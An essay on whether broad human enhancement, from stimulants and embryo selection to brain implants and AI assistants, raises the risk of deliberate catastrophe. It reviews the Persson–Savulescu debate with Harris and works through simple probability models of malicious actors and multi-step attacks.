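# Dual-use risk from broad human enhancement

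## What broad human enhancement is and how it can be misused

Human enhancement is any intervention that raises a person's abilities above what they would otherwise be. Some kinds act on the body, such as stimulant drugs, genetic selection and brain implants. Others are outside tools, such as AI assistants. Broad enhancement raises many abilities at once, such as reasoning, planning, technical skill and persuasion. Most people who want these gains hope to do better at work or to have healthier and cleverer children, but most forms of enhancement work just as well for someone with terrible aims.

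A broad human enhancement might make everyone who uses it a better planner, scientist and persuader. A cancer researcher who uses it designs better experiments, and a health official gets better at persuading people to get vaccinated. But if a very small number of users want to kill as many people as they can, it also helps them solve technical problems that used to stop them, keep a long project on course and win over helpers. Without making anyone's character worse, the enhancement may make the world more dangerous, or it may make it safer if doctors and police gain more from it than the would-be killers do. The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu began the modern debate by arguing that such gains in ability are dangerous unless people's values improve as well.

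*HIA and X-risk part 2*, an essay on human intelligence amplification, discusses something close to this imagined method. It defines intelligence as the ability to solve problems that are limited by thinking rather than by strength or money. This includes mathematics, engineering, political charisma, good judgement, creativity and performance under stress, but not kindness, agreeableness, determination or conscientiousness. Long projects, good or bad, require the last two, so even an amplifier this broad would leave some limits on what people can achieve. The essay considers gains of 30 to 50 IQ points, enough to turn an average person into a genius. No biological method available today comes close to producing gains that large.

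### The means of enhancement and how much they raise

The most discussed drugs are methylphenidate, prescribed for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, and modafinil, prescribed for narcolepsy. *Pharmacological cognitive enhancement* (Maslen, Faulmüller and Savulescu, 2014) reviewed trials in healthy people and found modest, inconsistent effects. One meta-analysis of methylphenidate found better long-term memory but no significant improvement in attention, mood or executive function (roughly, planning and self-control). Modafinil clearly helped sleep-deprived people. In rested adults, it improved performance on some tasks, made no difference on many and occasionally made performance worse. A double-blind trial of the amphetamine mixture Adderall, described in *Enhancement stimulants*, found no effect across many measures of executive function, memory and creativity, although it had too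 few participants to detect small effects.

More recent work has not changed this picture much. The 2026 review *Sleep deprivation* reports that modafinil reduces the loss of working memory after 36 hours awake, but that repeated doses may not sustain performance through longer sleep loss and may leave users overconfident. Drugs spread easily. According to *The Issue of “Smart Drugs” on the Example of Modafinil*, about 4.8 million American adults reported non-medical use of stimulants in 2015. But the gain is narrow, mostly in wakefulness and some kinds of memory, and it lets tired people do what they could already do when rested.

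Embryo selection for IQ acts on the next generation, and IQ matters for far more kinds of work. A couple using in vitro fertilisation (IVF) sends DNA data from their embryos to a company, which computes a polygenic score for each embryo by adding up the tiny effects of many DNA variants on a trait. The parents then choose which embryo to implant. *A Peter Thiel-backed startup says its AI can find a 14-point IQ* (Komando, 2026) describes the service, which the New York company Nucleus Genomics sells for about $6,000. The advertised 14 points are the gap between the best and the worst embryo in a batch. For parents who would otherwise have taken an embryo at random, the gain is the gap between the best and the average, which would be half of that, or 7 points. An outside analysis that Komando cites put the real advantage closer to 5.

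Simple arithmetic explains why these figures stay small. Siblings vary only half as much in their genes as the general population does, and embryos from one couple are siblings. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, a geneticist's critique, takes 14% as the most variation in IQ that a score of the current type could ever account for within families. IQ has a standard deviation of 15 points, so predicted IQ among one couple's embryos has a standard deviation of

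15 × √(0.14 / 2) ≈ 4 points.

The best of ten random draws from a bell curve is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, which gives a gain of about 6 IQ points. The critique's simulation of 100,000 families gives the same figure. Twenty embryos would raise the gain to a little over 7 points, but even ten healthy embryos is an optimistic number. For comparison, a person's IQ score typically changes by 8 points between two tests taken a month apart.

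Not everyone accepts that ceiling. *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* gives a figure of 6 to 9 extra points for the predictor of a rival company, Herasight. The disagreement is partly about measurement, since short IQ tests are noisy and a company that corrects for the noise will report a more accurate score. Even so, the estimates differ by only a few points, and both are far below the 30 to 50 points of the imagined amplifier.

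Embryo selection would also spread slowly. Only about 2 in 100 American babies start with IVF, and Porneso (2026), in *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do*, explains that ranking needs at least five embryos, which makes it a poor fit for infertile couples. A child chosen this year will not be doing adult work until the 2040s. Demand is less of an obstacle, at least if people act as they tell researchers they would. Dolan (2026), in *Public treats risks for low intelligence and heart disease similarly*, reported a study in which 61% of people were willing to screen embryos for non-medical traits. Doctors are more reluctant, and the American Society for Reproductive Medicine (ASRM, 2025) concluded that polygenic screening is not ready for clinical use, even to reduce disease risk.

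Gene editing could in principle go further, because it would not depend on the variants that the parents carry. *Scientists Concerned Latest Gene Editing of Human Embryos Could "Open the Floodgates"* (Tangermann, 2026) reported that scientists had edited human embryos at the single-cell stage. *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (Stein, 2026) described Origin Genomics, a startup that is trying to show that such editing can be safe, but its targets are genes that cause disease. Intelligence is a much harder target, since thousands of variants each contribute a little and an editor would have to change many of them at once. In SynBioBeta's *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos That Can Reduce Disease*, Jonathan Anomaly of Herasight said that editing of this sort "may be quite a few years away". Anomaly is more hopeful about growing eggs in the laboratory, which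 would give parents many more embryos to choose from. By the arithmetic above, though, even a thousand embryos would yield only about 13 points unless the genetic scores improve.

Brain–computer interfaces connect a brain to a computer through surgically implanted electrodes or sensors worn on the head. *The use and abuse of artificial intelligence (AI) for human enhancement* (Erler and Müller, 2025) reports that people with paralysis have used them to control tablets, wheelchairs, speech synthesisers and robotic limbs. The present benefit to healthy people is at best unproven, and it concerns attention and the control of machines more than reasoning. BrainCo sold a headband that it said would help train pupils' attention, and some Chinese schools tried it, but critics doubt both the claim and the accuracy of such headsets. Elon Musk has spoken of implants that lead to superhuman intelligence,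 but has given little detail on how they would do so. Headsets could spread as fast as any other consumer gadget, but implants carry risks of bleeding, infection and brain damage, which will keep most healthy people away from them for some time.

AI assistants differ from all of these in breadth. Erler and Müller had in mind voice assistants, diagnostic aids for doctors and automated financial advisers, each of which helps with a fairly narrow kind of decision. They expected the range to widen, and large language models have widened it. *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models* (Grinbaum and Adomaitis, 2023) classes these models as a "generalist technology" because one model produces outputs for a very wide range of purposes. The same assistant can help a user plan a project, write software, understand a scientific method and draft a persuasive letter.

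The gain from AI assistants can't be given as a single figure, the way a gain in IQ points can. Researchers measure it task by task as uplift, the improvement over a stated baseline, usually internet access alone, and they have run trials on dangerous skills in particular. An assistant that writes working code can give someone who cannot program a skill they lacked altogether, which 5 more IQ points would not do. The gain is also immediate, with no surgery and no wait for a child to grow up. Users don't have to get access through a large company. Grinbaum and Adomaitis point to a small model from Stanford in 2023, whose makers described it as easy and cheap to reproduce, and to models that run on devices with little computing power.

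### Whether an outside tool counts

Some philosophers would object that the last of these is not enhancement, because an enhancement has to change how a person's body or mind functions. They would call anything else just a useful tool, like a calculator, which does a long multiplication for its owner but leaves them no better at mathematics. Erler and Müller accept that AI advisers may not count as enhancements in this strict sense. They propose a wider category, "intellectual augmentation", which covers every improvement in decision-making and mental performance, including strict enhancements.

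The line between enhancing a person and giving them a tool is hard to draw. Erler and Müller compare a brain–computer interface that sharpens concentration by stimulating the brain with one that only alerts users when their attention has wandered. Both users concentrate better. According to the extended mind thesis, a device or notebook that someone relies on constantly can be part of that person's mind. If so, a calculator's owner may be better at mathematics for as long as the calculator is to hand. Philosophers also disagree about the baseline. Maslen and colleagues explain that some count any improvement on a person's earlier level as enhancement, others require a rise above what is normal for humans, and others count any improvement beyond correcting an illness.

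These distinctions matter a good deal for questions such as whether a student has cheated or whether an achievement is really one's own, but much less for misuse. An attack does its victims the same harm whether the attacker's new competence comes from their own body or from a laptop. The risk depends on what the person and the tool can do together, so the wide definition, which includes tools, is the useful one here.

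A company that runs an AI assistant on its own computers can watch how people use it, refuse some requests and close accounts. Nobody can do the equivalent to a person whose parents selected for intelligence. This difference depends on who controls the means of enhancement, which does not exactly match the distinction between tools and changes to the body. Someone who has downloaded a model can keep it, while a drug wears off by the evening.

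### Dual use, values and intent

People use "dual use" in two senses that are easily confused. The older sense is civil–military. United States export rules, as Grinbaum and Adomaitis quote them, call an item dual-use if it has both civil applications and applications in terrorism, warfare or weapons of mass destruction. Nuclear physics, which led to both power stations and bombs, is the standard example. Several means of enhancement are also dual-use in this sense. Erler and Müller mention reports that the American and Chinese militaries are considering brain–computer interfaces for silent communication and faster decisions, and researchers have tested modafinil on sleep-deprived pilots.

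In the other sense, a technology is dual-use if people can use it for good or for harm. This sense is the one that matters for the planner-scientist-persuader method, and it doesn't always match the military–civilian one. A soldier who takes a stimulant to defend a town is making military use of it, but not obviously a bad one, while a civilian who takes it to help plan a massacre is making a bad use that isn't military.

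Nearly everything is dual-use in the good–bad sense. Grinbaum and Adomaitis note that kitchen knives account for at least half of knife crimes, yet it would be very strange to hold the manufacturer responsible. They suggest a narrower test, under which something must have a demonstrable potential for large-scale harm through malevolent or negligent use. Broad enhancement does not fit this test neatly. A better memory is not a hazard in the way that a virus is, and many things people approve of, such as schooling, also raise abilities across the board, whatever people's aims. Whether a given enhancement is more like the knife or the virus depends on how much it adds to its users' abilities and on what it lets them do that they could not do before.

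Catastrophic misuse is the deliberate use of a capability to cause mass death or something worse. Fraud and ordinary murder are also misuse, but they are not catastrophic in this sense, no matter how many more of them an enhancement might cause.

The word "deliberate" also excludes accidents and negligence. Grinbaum and Adomaitis recall the scientists who altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could pass between mammals through the air, and who defended the work as a way to protect public health. It would be an accident if such a virus escaped despite every precaution, negligence if it escaped because the laboratory had skipped its safety checks, and misuse if somebody else repeated the work to start a pandemic. Greater ability need not affect the risk of all three in the same way. A more capable laboratory worker may well make fewer mistakes, and an overconfident one on modafinil may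 make more, but neither is much evidence about the risk from someone who wants to start a pandemic.

For that person, the key property of an enhancement is value discrimination, meaning any feature that makes it favour good aims. An enhancement could be limited to certain users, as under a licensing scheme, or to certain purposes, as when an AI assistant refuses a dangerous request. It could raise only certain capabilities, such as skill at detecting outbreaks. Or it could be combined with moral enhancement, an intervention meant to improve people's motives or conduct, such as their altruism or sense of justice. Modafinil has no value discrimination, since it will keep a poisoner awake as readily as a surgeon. Selecting embryos for IQ has none either, unless intelligence itself brings better values. *HIA and X-risk part 2* assumes open access, on the grounds that restricting intelligence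 amplification to good people would be largely infeasible and ethically fraught.

Broad enhancement speeds up both good and bad projects, but not necessarily by the same amount. A project's bottleneck is the step that holds it up because the people behind it lack the ability or resources to get past it. According to the essay, added intelligence helps more when the bottleneck is a very difficult idea than when it is money, legwork or official permission. A would-be mass killer whose bottleneck is technical understanding has much to gain from becoming a better scientist, while one who cannot get hold of the materials may gain very little.

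## The argument that enhancement without better values raises catastrophic risk

Persson and Savulescu published their argument in 2008 in *The Perils of Cognitive Enhancement*. By cognitive enhancement they meant improving abilities such as memory and reasoning, which is a large part of broad enhancement. They did not object to cognitive enhancement in general. In an early reply, *The perils of failing to enhance*, Fenton pointed out that Savulescu had previously argued for a moral obligation to provide enhancements that make people's lives go better.

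Persson and Savulescu (2011), in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, worried about a mismatch between human morals and human technology. Moral instincts evolved in small groups whose simple tools could affect only their immediate surroundings. Around the middle of the twentieth century, nuclear weapons gave a few states the power to destroy the world. Persson and Savulescu expected many more people, perhaps millions, to gain that power this century through biological weapons, nanotechnology, artificial intelligence or cyberterrorism.

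They summed up the 2008 argument in five claims. The bioethicist John Harris quoted all of them before attacking them (Harris (2010), in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*). In slightly simpler words, they are:

1. It is much easier to do great harm than to do an equal amount of good.
2. Scientific progress, which cognitive enhancement would speed up, increasingly allows small groups and even individuals to harm millions of people, for example with nuclear or biological weapons.
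3. Very few people may be immoral enough to want this, but a population the size of the Earth's is bound to contain some of them, unless humanity undergoes extensive moral enhancement.
4. Moral enhancement on that scale is not possible now and probably will not be soon.
5. So scientific progress is in one respect for the worse, because it makes the misuse of ever more effective weapons likelier. Cognitive enhancement adds to this badness by speeding progress up, until effective moral enhancement arrives.

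Three claims are enough for the conclusion: science provides the means of mass killing, the population includes people who want to use them, and moral enhancement offers no quick remedy. If progress puts mass killing within reach of more people, and some of them want to do it, then progress is worse in that respect, however easy or hard it is to do good.

Their conclusion, as worded, therefore does not depend on the claim that harming is easier than benefiting. That claim matters for the bigger question of whether the danger outweighs all the benefits of science. Douglas (2015), in *The Morality of Moral Neuroenhancement*, a survey of the debate, lists it as one of the reasons why no benefit of progress would be large enough to make the risk worth taking. Even so, Harris worked harder to refute this claim than any other.

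### Whether harming is easier than benefiting

In their 2008 paper, Persson and Savulescu noted that Seung-Hui Cho killed 32 people within a couple of minutes in the 2007 Virginia Tech shooting, and wrote that it is almost never possible to save that many lives in that time. Harris called this "manifestly absurd". Someone who raises the alarm when a school catches fire may save more people just as quickly. In December 2009, a passenger tried to set off a bomb on flight 253 as it approached Detroit with 290 people on board. Another passenger, Jasper Schuringa, restrained him with the crew's help, probably saving nine times as many people as Cho killed in about the same time.

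Persson and Savulescu replied that they had never denied that such rescues happen, but had argued that the chance to make one is rare. Most of their readers could kill several people on any day by driving into a crowd. Very few have ever had the chance to save as many, because that requires a large number of people to be in danger and the rescuer to be able to remove the danger.

This shows that opportunities to kill are more common than opportunities to save, but not that killing is easier when both are possible. The bomber on flight 253 had to get a bomb, smuggle it on board and make it work, and he failed. Schuringa needed little more than courage and quick reactions.

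The risk of catastrophic misuse depends on how many attacks people attempt and how many of those succeed. We can't infer much about either number from the fact that most people could kill on any given day and could rarely save anyone. Any attack also gives someone a chance to stop it, at least if they find out in time. Schuringa had the chance to save 290 people only because somebody was trying to kill them.

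The driver example is also awkward because killing people with a car takes no special ability, so enhancement would hardly make it easier. A very large number of people could do it every day and almost none do, so crowds are safe mainly because drivers don't want to kill anyone. Enhancement would make things worse only if there were some much larger harm that people want to do but don't yet have the ability to do. Persson and Savulescu's nuclear example doesn't supply one either. They imagine a "half-baked terrorist" who already has weapons-grade plutonium, but for most terrorists the main obstacle would be getting the plutonium.

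They also considered an objection based on charity. By their figures, most people in rich countries could save about 1,350 lives over a lifetime by giving to the most cost-effective aid agencies. They answered that donors can do this only because the world is so unequal and other people have built the agencies, so the donors can't take all the credit. A fair comparison, they said, would remove the laws and security measures that restrain killers and add "harm agencies" that offered cheap ways of killing. That may be fair for comparing how hard each act is in itself, but it is less helpful for estimating the actual risk, since the laws and the charities both exist.

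### Smallpox and the choice of weapon

Harris's other main counterexample was vaccination. Smallpox killed between 300 and 500 million people in the twentieth century before the World Health Organization's campaign eradicated it. A permanent cure keeps saving lives every year, so Harris thought it would save at least as many people as the disease had killed. He also rejected the claim that vaccines are slow. He argued that giving 32 children polio vaccine on sugar lumps takes about as long as Cho's shootings did, and that although the vaccine may have taken a long time to develop, the semi-automatic handgun took centuries.

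Persson and Savulescu replied that the smallpox eradication campaign ran from 1967 to 1977 and had to reach every country, even the worst governed. On what they called a generous estimate, it took ten years to save 300 million lives. They thought a deliberate release of the virus could kill as many people much faster, and would take less medical knowledge than inventing a vaccine.

The comparison somewhat understates the vaccine's benefits, because eradication has kept saving lives since 1977. If smallpox had kept killing about 4 million people a year, its average for the century up to then, it would have killed nearly 200 million more by now. This figure is crude because vaccination was already reducing deaths, but the number of lives saved keeps growing. The imagined attack would kill 300 million only if nobody contained the outbreak.

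Their second reply is better because it does not depend on comparing speeds. Even if protecting people from smallpox were as easy as infecting them, and everyone had been vaccinated, an attacker could still use something else, such as Ebola, which they describe as lethal in 90% of cases. Defenders must counter every method of attack, because an attacker needs only one that works.

How much this matters depends on how many such methods there are and who can get hold of them. In a footnote, Persson and Savulescu admitted that they had not specified whether other means of killing were accessible "to most of us most of the time" or only to some people some of the time, and they put the question aside. But a method that a few state laboratories can use creates a very different risk from one that any graduate student can use.

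### The many conditions that a life depends on

Persson and Savulescu also argue that, even if people had as many chances to save as to kill, saving a life would do less good than ending it would do harm. A person stays alive only while a great many conditions hold, and removing any one of them is enough to kill. They compare a life to a house of cards, which falls when a single card is removed. A killer takes away all the good that the victim's future would have contained, but a rescuer does not guarantee that future, because countless other things also have to go right.

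Persson and Savulescu's own definition of a benefit suggests that a rescue does no less good than a killing does harm, even though complicated things do seem easier to break than to keep working. To benefit someone, they say, is to act so that the person becomes better off than they would be without the action. If a woman with 40 good years ahead of her is drowning, someone who pulls her out gives her the same 40 years that a killer would take from her. Her doctors and the farmers who grow her food also deserve some credit for those years, but sharing the credit doesn't reduce the good the rescue does, which is what matters for weighing risks.

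They adopted this definition partly to answer another of Harris's charges, that their claim relied on a moral difference between acts and omissions. They denied this, but insisted that refraining from harm is not a benefit. If it were, benefiting people would be very easy, since everyone spends nearly all their time not killing anybody.

### Ultimate harm

The largest harm they discussed was "ultimate harm", an act that makes worthwhile life on Earth impossible forever. They thought that a superpower could do this with nuclear weapons, and that worthwhile life might otherwise have continued for thousands of years. They saw no equally large benefit, because nobody can guarantee that worthwhile life will last forever.

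Harris answered that if a madman can destroy the world with a doomsday machine, someone else can save it just as quickly by killing him first. Persson and Savulescu replied that this would do less good than the madman would have done harm, because another madman might try tomorrow or an asteroid might strike. As Douglas notes, they accepted that preventing ultimate harm might contribute to an indefinitely large benefit, but said it could not guarantee one.

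This reply has the same weakness as the argument about the drowning woman. Let V be the expected value of the future if the attack fails, allowing for later madmen and asteroids. A successful attack destroys V, and stopping the attack saves the same amount. The harm is therefore no larger than the benefit of preventing it, because the future that the attacker would destroy was never guaranteed either.

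Still, ultimate harm has to happen only once, so defenders have to prevent it every time. Savulescu made a similar point in a 2013 debate with Harris (Harris and Savulescu 2015, *A Debate about Moral Enhancement*). He said that scientific freedom had served people well in the past, but that some mistakes are now so catastrophic that nobody will be able to learn from them.

Persson and Savulescu also thought that people should be especially averse to losses this large. In their 2008 paper, they compared scientific advance to a lottery with a 1% chance of losing everything and a 2% chance of a small gain, and said it would be "almost crazy" to take part. As Fenton describes the lottery, it is a bad bet even for someone with no special fear of disaster, because the expected gain exceeds the expected loss only if the prize is worth more than half of everything the player owns. The comparison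 works only if the benefits of science are small, and Fenton denied that they are. They may be small for someone who is already healthy and rich, but not for people who live with disease, disability or failing crops.

Persson and Savulescu (2011) replied in *The turn for ultimate harm* that their argument relied on giving special weight to even very slight risks of major catastrophe, not on undervaluing the benefits. Many people would accept this weighting, but it is a substantial extra assumption that is not among the five claims.

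### The three conclusions

Someone might draw three conclusions from this. The mildest is that progress is worse in one respect. A stronger one is that technological development has been worse overall ever since it made ultimate harm possible. The third is a policy of halting cognitive enhancement until moral enhancement is ready. Much of the dispute with Harris was about which of these conclusions Persson and Savulescu held.

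Their official conclusion in 2008 was the mildest one, and they added that they had "not attempted to settle definitely the balance" between the good and bad sides of science. So mild a conclusion is hard to dispute, but it also applies to chemistry lessons. In *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, Gordon and Ragonese fairly describe what it means in practice: while effective moral enhancement is a long way off, there is "at least one good reason to consider opposing further cognitive enhancement". Other reasons may outweigh it.

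Other sentences in the 2008 paper went further. *Too Smart for Our Own Good*, an article by the journalist Ronald Bailey on the Oxford Martin School's website, quotes the paper's claim that the growth of knowledge will be "instrumentally bad for us on the whole". Harris quoted its claim that when more people have the power to destroy, a few malevolent ones are enough to create "an unacceptable increase of the risk of death and disaster". He called Persson and Savulescu's caveat about the balance disingenuous. That was harsh, but he had some grounds for reading the paper as a judgement on science overall. In their reply, Persson and Savulescu called this reading uncharitable, although they allowed that the passage he relied on could perhaps be read that way in some contexts.

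In their 2011 reply to Fenton, Persson and Savulescu speculated that technological development had become a change for the worse, all things considered, about half a century earlier, when it first provided the means of ultimate harm, and would stay that way until people could handle those means responsibly. They did not claim that technology had been a mistake since the Stone Age, although in a footnote to their reply to Harris they wrote that even this "might not be so implausible as it might seem". They cited a claim that well-fed hunter-gatherers of the Upper Palaeolithic had lived better than anyone since.

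Persson and Savulescu never called for a halt to cognitive enhancement. Harris wrote in 2010 that they "seem to argue" for putting it on hold, and he warned that people would die in the meantime of diseases that faster science might have cured. They answered that such a recommendation would hardly be coherent coming from them, because they wanted moral enhancement urgently and finding it would take more science, which cognitive enhancement might speed up. They asked why people could not have both. According to Douglas, they had already written in 2008 that holding back science and enhancement was unlikely to reduce the risk.

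Harris was not persuaded. In the 2013 debate he again said that Savulescu wanted to put a brake on science until moral improvement was widespread. Savulescu made the much narrower suggestion there that it might be right to limit some dangerous findings, such as how to make bird flu more infectious, to people with security clearance.

Harris is not alone in reading them this way. *On Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, a 2014 reply, describes them as holding that purely cognitive enhancement is "currently too risky". Gordon and Ragonese also think the worry about delay is reasonable. If cognitive enhancement is unacceptably risky without moral enhancement, and moral enhancement is a long way off, then it seems that people should wait.

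That inference also assumes that waiting is possible and would make people safer. Persson and Savulescu denied both. They saw almost no chance of reversing the growth of humanity's destructive power, and a delay would also hold up moral enhancement, their proposed remedy. Someone can consistently believe that a development is bad on balance and that trying to stop it would make matters worse. But their position is uncomfortable, as Gordon and Ragonese point out, because people would have to run the risks of faster science to get the moral enhancement that is supposed to protect them from those risks.

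### What would have to be false

Of the claims that support the mildest conclusion, the one about science is the most open to doubt. It is a forecast of what small groups will be able to do and how much enhancement will add. In 2008 Persson and Savulescu thought that a single person might not yet be able to eradicate all life on Earth, but might be able to soon. In the 2013 debate Savulescu predicted that within a decade people would be able to make weapons as powerful as smallpox in a backyard laboratory. By the end of 2023 there had been no attack with such weapons, but this is only weak evidence against him, because he predicted only that people would be able to make them. If materials or practical skills remain the bottleneck, enhancement may add much less danger than the argument assumes.

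It is harder to deny that some people want to cause mass harm, but the five claims leave out the arithmetic needed to work out how many of them matter. Harris thinks that improving people's thinking also improves their morals. He also objected that incompetence could be as dangerous as malice, borrowing the astronomer Martin Rees's term "global village idiot" for someone whose mistake causes a disaster. Persson and Savulescu agreed, and had said only that moral enhancement was necessary to remove the danger, not that it was sufficient. Harris accepted that moral enhancement by new biological means was a long way off.

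The stronger conclusion needs more, and a simple formula shows what. Let B be the ordinary benefits of enhancement, such as cures and better jobs, and let V again be the value of the future. Let m be the amount by which enhancement raises the probability of ultimate harm through misuse, and p the amount by which it lowers that probability by helping people to prevent other disasters. Let w be the special weight that Persson and Savulescu give to catastrophe. The overall value of enhancement is then

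B − w × V × (m − p).

If m is even slightly larger than p, a large enough w makes the total negative, despite benefits such as a cure for cancer. If p is larger than m, the same w makes enhancement look even better. Special concern about catastrophe therefore doesn't show whether enhancement is good or bad unless we also compare m with p. Fenton made essentially this point about climate change, which she thought might threaten human survival unless enhanced scientists and economists found a way to reverse it. Persson and Savulescu's own remedy, moral enhancement, also counts towards p, because they expected faster science to bring it sooner.

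Neither side estimated m or p. By the time Harris published *Moral Blindness* (2016), the two sides were arguing mainly about what counts as moral enhancement and whether it would take away people's freedom.

### Whether the enhancement has to be biological

The argument also applies to enhancement that isn't biological. Persson and Savulescu largely had biology in mind in their 2008 paper, and the bioethics site BioEdge quotes their list of means: drugs, implants and biological interventions, including genetic ones. But they also wrote that it would be bad for knowledge to keep growing by traditional means such as education, and that biological enhancement would make this worse. *The epidemiology of moral bioenhancement* accordingly attributes the danger to humanity's collective cognitive gains, which have produced its science and technology. The argument would therefore apply to an AI assistant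 that speeds up research as much as to a drug.

It is important to distinguish two ways enhancement could lead to harm. It might speed up science in general, so that dangerous technology exists sooner and anyone, enhanced or not, can misuse it. Or it might make a would-be killer better at using existing science. Persson and Savulescu's five claims are mostly about faster science. Fenton complained that their 2008 paper did not always separate scientific progress from the enhancement that drives it. Gordon and Ragonese describe the danger as coming from a corrupt minority who are themselves enhanced.

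Enhancement could make violent people more capable, and it could help well-meaning scientists make discoveries that violent people then read about and use. These risks call for different precautions, because keeping an enhancement away from violent people would prevent only the first.

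## How raising many abilities at once changes the number of dangerous actors

Broad enhancement can make a deliberate catastrophe more likely by increasing the number of people able to cause one and by making each attempt more likely to succeed. Nobody has measured either effect, so any calculation has to start from invented inputs. Such a calculation can show how the risk changes as abilities rise and which assumptions matter most, but not how large the risk is.

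### The number of people who are able

If ability follows a bell curve, about 1 person in 32,000 is at least four standard deviations above the average, which on the IQ scale would be a score of 160 or more. If only people that able could cause a catastrophe, a world of 8 billion would have roughly 253,000 of them.

Now suppose an enhancement raises everyone by one standard deviation, or 15 IQ points. The roughly 10.8 million people who were at least three standard deviations above the average now reach the threshold. The number of capable people grows 43-fold, although each person gains only moderately. The growth is so large because a bell curve falls steeply far from its centre, so many more people are just below a high threshold than above it.

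Most of these people would never want to kill anyone. If one in a million is malicious enough to want a catastrophe, and malice is equally common at every level of ability, the expected number of people who are both able and malicious rises from 0.25 to about 11. The one-in-a-million rate is also invented, but in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nick Bostrom (2019) thought it plausible that more than one person in a million would carry out mass destruction if it were easy, and that no threat of punishment would deter them.

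Smaller gains and lower uptake weaken the effect a lot. If everyone had the 6 extra IQ points that embryo selection might offer, the number of people above the threshold would grow fivefold, to about 1.3 million. If only 2% of people had them, the number would grow by 8%. But low uptake is reassuring only if malicious people are no more likely than anyone else to be enhanced. If every malicious person gained 15 points and nobody else did, the expected number of able and malicious people would still reach 11.

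### The chance that at least one exists

If a single person can cause a catastrophe, the important question is whether anyone at all is both able and malicious. Let A be the number of able people and r the fraction of them who are malicious. Each able person is harmless with probability 1 − r. If people are independent of one another, all of them are harmless with probability (1 − r)^A, so the probability that at least one is malicious is

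1 − (1 − r)^A ≈ 1 − e^(−rA).

The approximation is good when r is small, and rA is the expected number of people who are both able and malicious. Before the enhancement, rA is 0.25 and the probability of at least one such person is 22%. Afterwards, rA is about 11 and the probability is 99.998%.

These results depend heavily on the threshold, the level of ability that a catastrophe requires. Only the threshold varies in the table, while the enhancement and the rate of malice stay the same.

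| Ability required (standard deviations above the old average) | People able, before and after | Expected number able and malicious, before and after | Chance of at least one, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10.8 million; 182 million | 11; 182 | over 99.99%; over 99.99% |
| 4 | 253,000; 10.8 million | 0.25; 11 | 22%; over 99.99% |
| 5 | 2,300; 253,000 | 0.002; 0.25 | 0.2%; 22% |
| 6 | 8; 2,300 | 0.000008; 0.002 | 0.0008%; 0.2% |

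If causing a catastrophe requires ability four or five standard deviations above the mean, enhancement greatly raises the chance that at least one person both can and wants to cause one. If the threshold were three, the world would already contain about 11 such people without enhancement. If it were six, even an enhanced population would probably contain none.

The same formula works for repeated years as well as for many people. An NDU Press article (2018) applies it to nuclear terrorism: if the chance of a successful attack is 10% a year for 50 years, at least one attack is almost certain (99.5%). According to the article, this reasoning persuaded the investor Warren Buffett to stop his companies from insuring against nuclear terrorism. But the conclusion depends on the yearly figure. At 1% a year, the chance over 50 years is about 40%.

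### If malicious people are less able than others

So far we have assumed that malice is equally common at every level of ability. Suppose instead that malicious people are less able on average. If one person in a million is malicious, there are 8,000 such people in the world. If their average ability is half a standard deviation below the general average, a threshold four standard deviations above the general average is 4.5 above theirs. The expected number who reach it is 0.027, and the chance that at least one does is 2.7%.

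Raising everyone by one standard deviation brings the expected number up to 1.9 and the chance to 84%. The negative correlation makes the world safer both before and after the enhancement, but it also makes the expected number grow 68-fold instead of 43-fold. This is because the lower the malicious group starts, the further out on its bell curve the threshold lies, and the curve falls proportionally faster there. A deficit of a full standard deviation would exactly cancel the enhancement, leaving the enhanced world with the same 22% chance as the original one.

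The reason for the correlation also matters. A violent upbringing might both damage people's schooling and make them hateful, in which case raising their ability later would not change the hatred. But if ability itself makes people less malicious, as Harris believes, the enhancement also shrinks the group of 8,000. If the rate of malice fell by 39% with each standard deviation of ability, that would produce a deficit of half a standard deviation. The enhancement would then reduce the malicious group to about 4,900, and the expected number above the threshold would be 1.1 rather than 1.9, which is still about 40 times higher than before the enhancement. How malice and ability are related is an empirical question.

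### Projects with several steps

Even an able and malicious person may fail to cause a catastrophe. Analysts often estimate the chance that an attack succeeds with an event tree, a method that engineers use to study nuclear reactors. They split the attack into a sequence of steps, assign each step a probability of success given that the earlier steps succeeded, and multiply the probabilities together (Downes and Hobbs, 2017, *Nuclear terrorism and virtual risk*).

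If a project has five independent steps, each with a 0.3 chance of success, the chance that all five succeed is 0.3⁵, or 0.24%. A narrow tool that raises one step from 0.3 to 0.9 triples this to 0.73%. Even a perfect narrow tool, which made one step certain, would multiply it by only 3.3. A broad enhancement that raises every step from 0.3 to 0.6 doubles the chance at each of the five steps, which multiplies the total by 32, to 7.8%. The broad enhancement improves each step by less than the narrow tool improves its one step, but it makes the project more than ten times as likely to succeed as the narrow tool does.

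Economists know this structure from Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*. The space shuttle Challenger had thousands of components, and it exploded because the cold made one kind, the O-rings, malfunction. Kremer proposed that a lot of production works like this. Each of n tasks has a quality q, the expected share of the product's value that survives the worker's performance, and output is proportional to

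q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ.

In this model a firm can't make up for low quality with quantity, so two mediocre chefs can't replace one good one. Small differences in skill across all tasks produce large differences in output. Kremer offered this as part of the reason some countries are so much richer than others.

An improvement at one task also helps more when the other tasks are more likely to succeed. In the five-step project, raising one step from 0.3 to 0.4 adds 0.08 percentage points to the chance of success if the other steps are at 0.3. If they are at 0.6, it adds 1.3 percentage points, 16 times as much. Kremer used this property to explain why firms put highly skilled workers together. It also explains why gains in planning, science and persuasion do more together than we would expect from looking at each alone.

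Broad enhancement has less of an advantage when the steps differ greatly in difficulty. Suppose four steps each have a 0.9 chance of success and the fifth has a 0.01 chance. Making the four easy steps certain would multiply the overall chance of success by only about 1.5, whereas a narrow tool that raised the hard step to 0.5 would multiply it by 50. So a narrow tool can be more dangerous than a broad one if it removes the bottleneck. Broad enhancement is most dangerous when a project has many moderately hard steps, or when nobody knows in advance which step will be the bottleneck.

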